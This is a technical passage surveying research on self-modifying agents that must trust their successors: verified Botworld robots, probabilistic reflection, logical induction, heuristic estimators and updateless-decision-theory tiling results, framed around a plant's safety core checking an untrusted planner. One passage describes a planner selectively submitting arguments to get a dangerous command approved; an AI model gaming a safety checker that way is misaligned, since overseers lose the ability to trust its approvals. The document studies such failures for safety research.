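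Kumar had already begun a project to fill this gap. In *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, the project's page at the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) proposed to implement toy agents that reason about their own modifications. The institute recommended a grant of $36,750. The agents would run in Botworld, a toy environment that MIRI had released for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a simulated world that changes by fixed rules, containing robots that can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The robots' programs are part of the world and can be changed by other robots, so the standard model of an agent that exchanges signals with a separate environment doesn't fit them.

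Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, set out to build a Botworld robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. Each robot has an untrusted *suggester* and a simple *verifier*, like the plant's planner and core. At each step, the robot follows this procedure.

1. Run a default program to get a default action and a default program for the next step.
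2. Give these to the suggester, along with what the robot has observed. The suggester returns another action, another program and a theorem.
3. Check that the theorem has the right form. It must say that the suggestion leads to at least as good a result as the default.
4. Carry out the suggestion if the theorem passes, and the default otherwise.

Stating such a theorem requires saying what would happen if the robot acted differently. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore described the state of Botworld with a hole where the robot's action belongs, which either the default or the suggestion can fill. They formalised Botworld in HOL and designed the robot, whose programs run in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. But they only partly proved the design correct, and their library for model polymorphism was still unfinished in 2017.

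Two problems slowed Kumar and Fallenstein. CakeML had no verified way to run code that arrives while a program is running, so they had to paste the suggester's text into the robot's program beforehand. The proofs were also growing too large. A suggester has to reason in inner HOL about a copy of Botworld, a measure of how well things turn out, and the machinery of model polymorphism. All of these require definitions, and the reflection library's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. The two were working on a version that would treat as many definitions as possible as axioms.

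They thought that a self-improving Botworld robot was possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools. The year before, Soares had said the project was going slowly because HOL itself needed further development.

Some of the missing tools now exist. Myreen, Tan and colleagues added an Eval command to CakeML, which lets a running program compile and execute new code, and extended the compiler's verification to cover it. As far as they know, this made CakeML the first verified environment that can run a theorem prover of the standard design. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, builds on the self-formalisation of HOL and can be downloaded from CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*.

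A developer who goes by emberian has since used HOL4, CakeML and Candle to build *svenvs*, a system that approves its own modifications. The developer reports machine-checked proofs that the system can adopt an improved proof checker for the same logic without running into Löb's theorem, which agrees with the argument for faithful checkers. The system has not replaced its trusted kernel while running, and the proofs still assume the step in which a core certifies a successor with a stronger logic. The developer intends to get that step from Fallenstein and Kumar's large-cardinal library, but says that building the library takes more processing power and memory than the project has. This is one person's account of unreviewed work, though it fits the scaling trouble that Kumar and Fallenstein reported in 2017.

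## Probabilistic self-trust and logical induction

Löb's theorem stops a consistent core from proving that all its own theorems are true. A reasoner that works with probabilities could have a weaker trust in itself. If it learns that it will later give a command a 95 per cent chance of being safe, it could give the command about the same chance now. Stating this precisely requires a system that can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities without creating a paradox.

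### Knowing one's own probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász described such a system in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly if it is not true.

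The system's language has a symbol P for the system's own probabilities. These obey the usual laws, so every theorem has probability 1, and P(φ) is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". They also obey a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if φ has probability 0.62, the system gives probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63. The same holds for any narrower interval around 0.62, but the system need not give probability 1 to "P(φ) is exactly 0.62".

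The strict inequalities matter. A reader of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an online guide to the draft, quoted a version with the condition a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, which no system can satisfy. If P(φ) is 0.62, for example, setting a and b to 0.62 would require the system to be certain that P(φ) lies strictly between 0.62 and 0.62.

Let G be the sentence "the system assigns G a probability of less than 30%". In symbols, G is equivalent to P(G) < 0.3.

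1. Suppose that P(G) is below 0.3. By the reflection principle, "P(G) < 0.3" has probability 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose that P(G) is above 0.3. Then "P(G) > 0.3" has probability 1, so G has probability 0, which is again a contradiction.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The system assigns probability 1 to "P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301", but only 0.3 to "P(G) is below 0.3". G is false when viewed from outside the system. The system avoids a contradiction because it cannot determine whether P(G) is below 0.3.

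Proving that such a system exists requires a *fixed-point theorem*, which gives conditions under which a process leaves at least one input unchanged.

1. Take any assignment of probabilities P that obeys the usual laws. Call another such assignment P′ a *partner* of P if P′ gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".
2. P has at least one partner, because the true statements about P are consistent with the theory. Any weighted average of two partners is also a partner.
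3. Suppose that assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and that their partners approach P′. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some n onward. The partners from that point all give the statement probability 1, so P′ does too. P′ is therefore a partner of P.
4. Under these conditions, the fixed-point theorem guarantees an assignment that is its own partner. That assignment obeys the reflection principle.

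Step 3 would fail for intervals that include their endpoints, since a value at an endpoint can be the limit of values outside the interval. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the online post that presented the result, Christiano brought the fixed-point idea to a week-long workshop, where the group worked it out. The theorem shows that the probabilities exist but not how to compute them, according to the post.

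*How to express self-referential probability* offers another solution to the paradoxes. It builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. The paper's version of the principle begins "if it is true that φ has probability at least α". G need not be true or false in this theory, so the principle need not apply to it.

The 2013 system also differs from provability in how it treats sentences that support themselves. By Löb's theorem, a sentence equivalent to its own provability is always provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a similar theorem for "this sentence is probably true". An original calculation shows why such a theorem would have to differ from Löb's. Let H be equivalent to P(H) > 0.7. If P(H) is above 0.7, reflection makes it 1, and if below, 0. The only other possibility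 is exactly 0.7. So H can have probability 0, while the corresponding sentence about proofs must be a theorem.

However, the reflection principle is not enough for the core, because it concerns the probabilities a system has now, which the system already knows almost exactly. A core that considers an upgrade, or just expects to think for longer, needs some reason to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached.

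### A market in mathematical sentences

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Safe(c) raises the same difficulty. The simulation and the axioms determine whether it is true, but running the simulation far enough to find out might take years.

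In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to sentences before they are proved or disproved, and to improve those probabilities day by day. They treat each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the sentence's probability, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60 per cent.

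- A *deductive process* lists theorems of T. By day n it has listed finitely many, for example all those with proofs of at most n characters.
- The *market* sets a price for every sentence each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.
- A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling. It may use all the prices up to and including today's, but its orders must change continuously as the prices change. The trader is *efficient* if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

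The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and the deductive process has not settled most of them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's cash and shares under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

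Suppose a market keeps "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the theorem on day 10. Until then the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, every purchase guarantees a 50-cent profit, so the trader exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that T never proves. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, as in Weaver's example of "A or □A". A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares together are worth at least $10. To prevent repeated profits like this, the two prices must eventually add up to at least about $1.

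By the same reasoning, a logical inductor can assign high probability to provable sentences before their proofs are found. Suppose that an efficient program writes out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and that T proves all of them. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof and collect at least a cent of profit. In the plant, the planner might propose a series of commands that are all provably safe, but only by proofs too long to write down. The inductor would come to assign high probability to each command's safety long before any checker could confirm it.

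### How the algorithm sets its prices

A computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues combines all efficient traders into one and sets prices that the combined trader cannot beat. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes the logical induction criterion as only a partial solution to the problem of reasoning with incomplete knowledge of logic.

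With a single trader, the algorithm adjusts trial prices by raising the price of each share the trader would buy and lowering the price of each share it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices the trader can't make a profit, because it buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0. A computer can only approximate these prices, so the algorithm searches for fractions at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain over all days to at most $1.

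To handle all traders at once, the algorithm lists every efficient trader and lets the kth one start trading on day k. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then adds the copies into one combined trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget $b a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the combined trader can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and so would the combined trader. But the prices keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

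Without the continuity condition, suitable prices might not exist. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. This trader would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must trade nothing at some price in between.

This condition also handles the sentence about 30 per cent. For each day n, let Gₙ be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents". As n grows, the price of Gₙ on day n approaches 30 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The 2013 system gave its sentence a probability of exactly 0.3, but nobody could compute it. A program can compute these prices, although they reach 0.3 only in the limit.

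### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor's prices today agree on average with its later ones. Let f(n) be a later day, such as day n² or day 2ⁿ, and let the φₙ be sentences that an efficient program can write out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_{f(n)}(φₙ)],

where Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to 0 as n grows. If today's price were regularly below the expected later price, a trader could buy today and sell later.

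Trust requires more than agreement on average. Suppose that Safe(c) costs 60 cents today, and that today's prices for sentences about its later price imply a 40 per cent chance that it will cost 96 cents and a 60 per cent chance that it will cost 36 cents. The table shows two ways today's prices might relate the later price to whether Safe(c) is true.

| Later price of Safe(c) | Chance of that price | Chance that c is safe in that case, with trust | Without trust |
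|---|---|---|---|
| 96 cents | 40% | 96% | 75% |
| 36 cents | 60% | 36% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Both columns agree with today's price of 60 cents and with the expected later price, which is also 60 cents. But in the last column, today's prices treat a later price of 96 cents as a sign of a 75 per cent chance. The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. In rough form, it states that

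Eₙ[φₙ, given that P_{f(n)}(φₙ) > p] ≳ p.

Today's inductor assigns φₙ a probability of at least about p, conditional on its own later price for φₙ exceeding p. This holds even if today's price for φₙ is low.

The exact theorem replaces the condition with a gradual switch Sₙ. The switch is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ and 1 if it exceeds pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a small positive number. In between, it rises evenly from 0 to 1. Counting φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

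Eₙ[φₙ · Sₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Sₙ].

The sign ≳ means that if the left side falls short of the right, the gap shrinks to 0 as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ[Sₙ] gives the rough form, provided Eₙ[Sₙ] does not shrink towards 0.

A trader can profit from the distrustful prices in the table. This sketch treats the switch as either on or off, sets p at 95 cents, and uses two contracts.

- The first pays $1 if the later price exceeds 95 cents and c is safe. It costs 40% × 75% = 30 cents.
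- The second pays $1 if the later price exceeds 95 cents, whether or not c is safe. It costs 40 cents.

The trader buys 100 of the first contract for $30 and sells 95 of the second for $38, leaving $8. If the later price is 36 cents, neither contract pays anything and the trader keeps the $8. If it is 96 cents, the first contracts become worth exactly as much as 100 shares of Safe(c). The trader sells 100 such shares for $96, pays $95 on the second contracts and ends with $9.

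So the trader gains at least $8 either way and never risks more than $87. If the market made this mistake infinitely often, the trader could exploit the market by repeating the deal. With trustful prices, the first contract would cost 40% × 96% = 38.4 cents, and the same deal would start with a loss of 40 cents.

The gradual switch lets the trader sell shares in proportion to Sₙ, so that its orders change continuously with the price. It also keeps the theorem true for paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so a good reasoner should give it a probability of 0 on that condition, not 50 per cent, and a theorem with a sharp condition would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductor assigns φₙ a very low probability on the condition that its later price is exactly 50 cents, but roughly 50 per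 cent on the condition that the price is extremely close to 50 cents.

### Confidence in the axioms

If a theory T is consistent, a reasoner that relies on proofs in T cannot prove that consistency, but a logical inductor over T can become confident that T has no contradiction up to a given length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

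This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because T can prove each of these sentences. A program could check every string of at most f(n) symbols and find that none proves a contradiction. The inductor's advantage is that it assigns the sentence a high probability long before such a search could finish.

The result also covers stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA comes to give high prices to sentences stating that ZFC has no short contradiction, where "short" can again mean any computable length. By contrast, a core in a tower of theories could not support a theory above its own level. An inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of them, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

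But the price of the general sentence "T is consistent" does not approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. If T is sound, its consistency is such a sentence. The market therefore continues to assign some probability to a non-standard number coding a contradiction, even after it prices every finite case highly.

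A different algorithm could not easily fix this. Haim Gaifman had proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a statement about all numbers should approach certainty as it sees more instances. No computable method can do this and also have logically consistent probabilities in the limit. Weaver found a similar gap between "T proves every instance" and "T proves the general statement".

It matters for the pressure limit, because Safe(c) covers infinitely many steps when the command c stays in force indefinitely. If c is safe but T cannot prove it, the price of Safe(c) settles below $1. A core that required a high enough price would never pass c.

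### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Löb's theorem applies when T proves □A → A. The self-trust theorem does not supply such a proof, because it states only an inequality between prices, which may fail by some amount on any given day.

The two kinds of trust also concern different facts. Applied to 0 = 1, Löb's theorem concerns T's consistency, which no finite search can establish. An inductor's trust concerns the probability it will assign to 0 = 1 on a particular later day. A computation that halts produces that probability, so T can prove whether it exceeds 0.95. The inductor can safely assign a probability near 0 to the claim that it does.

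Löb's proof uses a sentence B that is equivalent to "if T proves B, then A". If A is 0 = 1, the counterpart for prices is "if my price today exceeds 95 cents, then 0 = 1", which amounts to "my price today is at most 95 cents". In Löb's proof, T proves B and from that derives A. In the market, the price of the counterpart stays close to 95 cents, just as the price of Gₙ stayed close to 30, so it never reaches the near-certainty that the next step would need.

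A conclusion can also have a lower price than the premises it follows from. If T proves φ and φ → ψ, it also proves ψ. But if φ and φ → ψ each cost 95 cents, ψ may cost only 90 cents, even when the prices obey the laws of probability. Each further step can lower the price by another 5 cents, so the conclusion of a long argument may be worth nothing. This loss is a drawback of using probabilities, but it also helps keep the trust consistent.

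### What a core could rely on

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows, so they guarantee nothing about a particular day, which is what the plant's engineers need to know about. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. An inductor could therefore price "it is safe to shut the relief valve and run the burner at full power" at 99 cents for the first million days, and the plant might close before the prices improved.

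There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence φ and every price below $1, a day after which φ must cost more than that price if T proves φ. One could then decide whether T proves φ by searching in parallel for a proof of φ and for a day on which its price is too low for a theorem. If φ has no proof, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences T proves, so no such program exists.

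A price is also a looser guide to risk than it seems. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences that T can settle, and for infinitely many n, the nth sentence has a price of about 95 cents on day n. The share of true sentences among these may not converge, but if it does, it converges to about 95 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a group depend on the same unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents for each sentence is reasonable, but after a group of a billion true sentences, almost all the sentences so far are true, and a later, larger group of false ones can make most of them false.

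In the plant, a thousand commands might all depend on one unsettled fact about how the relief valve behaves in the simulation. Either all of the commands would then fail or none would, so a price of 95 cents for each would not mean about fifty scattered failures.

The trust also extends only to the inductor's own later prices. In the trading argument, the trader can sell its shares at the later price because that price belongs to the same market. If a different program had announced a probability of 96 per cent, nobody in this market would have to buy at 96 cents, and the trader would have no certain profit. Two logical inductors over the same theory can disagree forever about a sentence that the theory does not settle. An upgraded core is a different program, so the self-trust theorem alone does not justify the old core in approving it.

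Finally, the algorithm is far too slow to run, so a core could not use its prices. Each day it searches through lists of possible prices by brute force and checks each list against every way of marking the relevant sentences true or false. Just 100 independent sentences can be marked in about 10³⁰ ways. The algorithm also cannot direct its computation to Safe(c) when the core has to decide about c. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out but that has influenced practical methods. They suggest that engineers might one day justify a practical system by relating it to this ideal.

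### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from something closer to the core's checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "proved", "refuted" or "don't know". The paper proposes looking for a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a statement or a quantity and a set of informal arguments, and always returns a best guess.

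The arguments would by default treat two events as independent, and multiply their probabilities, when nothing is known about how the events are related. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. The same rule predicts as many pairs that differ by 1, which is badly wrong because one number in each such pair is even. Once somebody points this out, the estimator should revise its answer.

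Because every estimate is open to revision, such a program could trust itself without proving that it is sound. It would presume that its estimates are right on average and drop the presumption in any case where an argument showed a bias. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a property that makes part of this exact. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ contain only some of those arguments. The estimator has the *iterated estimation* property if

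G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

So if one argument gives an estimate of 90.5, the program's guess from that argument alone of its estimate after seeing a second is also 90.5. A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires that, in the program's own judgement, the error in the estimate from both arguments be uncorrelated with any estimate made from the same arguments or some of them. If they were correlated, the program could already predict part of its error and correct it.

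Iterated estimation resembles the theorem that an inductor's price today equals its expected later price. For an inductor, the equation holds only in the limit, whereas an estimator with this property would satisfy it exactly for every set of arguments, including the first. That would suit a core much better, but someone still has to find a good estimator with this property. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six more basic properties, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator that had them all.

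A further difficulty is that the core's planner would choose the arguments. Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth, so a planner trying to get a dangerous command approved could submit only the valid arguments that raise the command's estimated safety. Iterated estimation does not prevent this. It requires that the program not expect a given set of further arguments to shift the estimate in a particular direction, but the planner can pick the set after seeing which way each argument shifts it.

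## From probabilistic self-trust to approving a successor

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is about beliefs. A core that hands over the plant must also expect its successor to make good choices, which accurate beliefs don't guarantee. Suppose a successor would assign every command the correct probability of being safe, but would then approve whichever command produces most, as long as that probability is above 50 per cent. The old core could agree with all of these probabilities and still have good reason not to give the successor control of the plant.

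To approve a successor, the old core must assign a value to letting the successor decide, knowing the successor's decision rule but not what it will decide. The core must then compare that value with the value of fixing the decision now.

### What Armstrong's observation leaves open

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, writing up results from a MIRI workshop, observed that Löb's theorem fails for reasoners that use probabilities. The probabilistic counterpart would be that if a system proves "if A has a probability of at least 95 per cent, then A", it also proves A. This fails when A is 0 = 1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that the negation has a probability of at least 96 per cent. It also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and therefore that 0 = 1 has a probability of at most 4 per cent. This refutes the condition "0 = 1 has a probability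 of at least 95 per cent". Because a refuted condition implies anything, the system proves that the condition implies 0 = 1, but if it is consistent it does not prove 0 = 1 itself.

The usual proof fails at the counterpart of condition D3. If B has a probability of at least 95 per cent, the system is nearly certain only that B's probability is at least some value slightly below 95 per cent. The argument therefore reaches only "if B has a probability of at least 95.1 per cent, then A", but it needs the same statement with 95 per cent to conclude B.

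*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that probabilistic self-trust faces no Löbian obstacle, though some arguments for cooperation that rely on Löb's theorem no longer work. This removes an objection to approving a successor but doesn't give a reason to approve one. As Demski and colleagues point out, Armstrong did not prove a positive tiling result.

Such systems also have limited self-knowledge. The 2013 system of Christiano and others obeys its reflection principle, but the principle describes the system from outside. According to the impossibility result *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a system of this kind must assign zero probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey a version of the principle written in its own language. A parent of this design would therefore have to assign zero probability to that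 claim about an exact copy of itself.

### Two attempts from 2018

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts, lists two attempts at a positive result by Diffractor. The earlier post presents a theorem that Diffractor credits to someone else. An agent chooses between two actions at each step, using a logical inductor's estimates of the utility each will lead to. The utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, though later actions matter less and less. Under one main assumption, the agent eventually expects no gain from handing its next few decisions to any efficient program that lists actions without looking at the inductor's estimates. The gain would shrink to nothing anyway because later actions matter so little, so the theorem scales it up by more and more as time passes.

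The main assumption is that the agent comes to assign the same expected utility to "I act" and "I take this particular action", where the action is the one it will actually take. This must hold even if somebody has tampered with the last few actions. The condition is demanding because an agent gets little evidence about situations its own behaviour never leads to, such as a rewrite of its own code.

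Two further restrictions make the theorem too weak for the plant. First, the rival programs must be simple enough for the agent to work out their actions in advance, but a useful upgrade reacts to future sensor readings. Second, the number of steps handed over must stay fixed. Trust over a longer stretch requires more of the approximate equalities to hold at once, and if the stretch keeps growing, some of them may always be too inaccurate to use. Diffractor compared this to a swimmer who knows that anyone who keeps swimming will reach a receding island, but who may stay on the beach for fear of giving up on the way.

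*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* considers only one step ahead. Each program outputs an action and the program that will run next. The paper examines whether a program that maximises expected utility would choose a successor that does the same. The argument needs four assumptions.

- "I act" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take.
- The environment is fair, so learning that a maximiser chose an action is not bad news about that action.
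- A maximiser can work out what any rival program would do, and copy it.
- The agent's current estimates agree on average with its later ones, even after it assumes that it will take a certain action now.

Suppose the present agent judges some rival program to be a strictly better successor than a maximiser. At the next step, the maximiser could compute the rival's action and choice of successor, and copy both if nothing looked better. So by its own estimates at that step, it would do at least as well as the rival. The present agent trusts those estimates, so it also expects the maximiser to do at least as well, which contradicts the supposition.

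The copying assumption is the one that fits the plant poorly. Diffractor gives the example of an environment that rewards a dance the agent only half remembers. If another program knows the steps and the agent can't work out what that program would do, the agent has a reason to hand over control. The plant's core is in the same position whenever the planner proposes a successor that reaches decisions the core couldn't reach in time.

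Designers often have agents explore by occasionally acting at random, because an agent that never tries an action has no sound basis for estimating its value. But a successor that explores no longer does at least as well as every rival, so the argument fails. The proof also needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit. A commenter disputed the fourth assumption. Diffractor replied that the agent needs it only for statements it will settle by the next step, and later became less confident about it.

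### *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues define trust as a relation between two moments of decision. The agent at one moment trusts the agent at another if, when it has the chance, it does not prefer to make any of a stated list of modifications to the other. Each agent has a *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation it might make, where an observation includes the agent's memory. A self-modifying action fixes the actions that the policy assigns to some observations. For example, the plant's core might set the valves now and fix how it will respond to a high reading at noon.

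The agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. They judge an action by the probabilities they had before making any observation. A standard puzzle shows why. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no such reason to modify itself.

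UDT 1.1, one of the two versions of Dai's theory, chooses the whole policy at once, which makes tiling easy to prove. If only outward behaviour affects utility, then for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this result involves hardly any trust, because a single computation has made every decision in advance. It doesn't fit the principle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called Vingean, under which a parent should not need to predict its successor's actions.

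UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time, without knowing what it would do after others, so it can settle on a worse policy than it could have chosen. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press at the second, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. It would then gain by modifying itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues prove a theorem by assuming that every action in a better policy also looks better by itself. They find this unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming that the agent is confident in its decisions.

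Their main theorem is more informative. In the table, a *pair* is an action now and a response later, and the best pair has the highest expected utility.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes exactly one response, to some other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Fixing a later response is worth the same as taking the same outward action now and learning that the later response will be that one anyway |
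| Faith in Joint Argmax | Learning only that the later response will come from the best pair is worth at least as much as the best pair |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this leads to |

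Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose the core considers setting the valves to *a* now and fixing the later response as *b*.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as setting the valves to *a*, given that the later response is *b*.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth at most as much as the best action now, given that the later response comes from the best pair.
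4. By Action Coordination, the later response that looks best by itself comes from the best pair, so the condition in step 3 can refer to that response.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the core will choose that response anyway, so the condition adds nothing. The modification is therefore worth at most as much as the best action that leaves the later decision alone.

The argument relies mainly on Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the core estimates that the pressure has a 97 per cent chance of staying below the limit if the later burner setting is low, 96.8 per cent if it is medium and 94 per cent if it is high. Comparing these estimates will obviously select the low setting, but with millions of possible responses instead of three settings, the comparison may take most of the computation, and the core has not done it yet. Suppose the core is 90 per cent sure that the comparison will select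 the low setting, and thinks it will otherwise select the high one. It then estimates a 96.7 per cent chance of staying below the limit if it uses whichever setting the comparison selects, so it would rather fix the low setting now.

The assumption rules this out by requiring the core to value the unknown choice at 97 per cent or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent must know how good its future actions will be even if it doesn't know what they are.

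Limited Self-Modification excludes the case the plant's engineers care about most, installing a new program, because that changes the response to almost every observation, not just one. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could relax this restriction considerably, but not entirely, since an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change. The result also shows only that the core has no wish to interfere with its own later decisions. It does not show that the core would accept a better program, and it protects the pressure limit only if the core's utility already does.

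The proof also requires an agent that can assign expectations to its own expectations. Logical induction seems like a natural basis for this, but a UDT agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent's beliefs also change as it thinks, even if it observes nothing new, so an "observation" has to include its complete list of prices. A sentence stating this list is far longer than any sentence on it. In an appendix, Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that extends the prices to such long sentences. They only conjecture that it will lead to a tiling theorem.

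### When trust is slightly wrong

A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers the case where Faith in Joint Argmax holds only up to an error ε. In the burner example, ε is 0.3 percentage points, the difference between 97 and 96.7. The five-step proof uses the assumption only at step 3, and the later steps are exact, so no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also hold only approximately, their errors are added to ε.

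This bounds the harm from a mistaken modification. Suppose the core can fix only the medium setting, which it values at 96.8 per cent. It expects 96.7 per cent from leaving the decision alone, so it fixes the medium setting. The later core would have chosen the low one, so the loss is 0.2 points, which is less than ε. A core that knew its ε could avoid such mistakes by modifying itself only for apparent gains above ε, but it would also reject real improvements smaller than ε.

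The follow-up also shows that, under further conditions, an agent that learns from experience can make its average error over all rounds so far tend to 0. One version assumes that what the agent does in one situation is statistically independent of what it does in another. Another drops that assumption but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent does not have to try irreversible self-modifications. In the plant, however, the ordinary actions include shutting the relief valve and running the burner at full power, and that combination is too dangerous to try even once.

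### Adding up the errors

Now suppose each upgrade may slightly lower the chance of staying within the pressure limit. The following calculation is original. Let the first core have a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the pressure below the limit for as long as the plant runs, and let the nth upgrade lower that chance by at most εₙ. After N upgrades, the engineers can guarantee only a chance of 99.9 per cent minus the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N. The table gives this sum, in percentage points, for three ways of setting εₙ.

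| Allowance for the nth upgrade | Total after 10 | Total after 1,000 | Total after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | No guarantee left |
| 1/n | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) | 0.91 | 0.999 | Just under 1 |

With a fixed allowance of 0.1 points per upgrade, the guarantee falls to 98.9 per cent after ten upgrades and to zero after 999. The plant may still be safe, since each upgrade may have lost less than its allowance, but the engineers no longer have a guarantee. Halving the allowance would only double the number of upgrades before the guarantee reaches zero.

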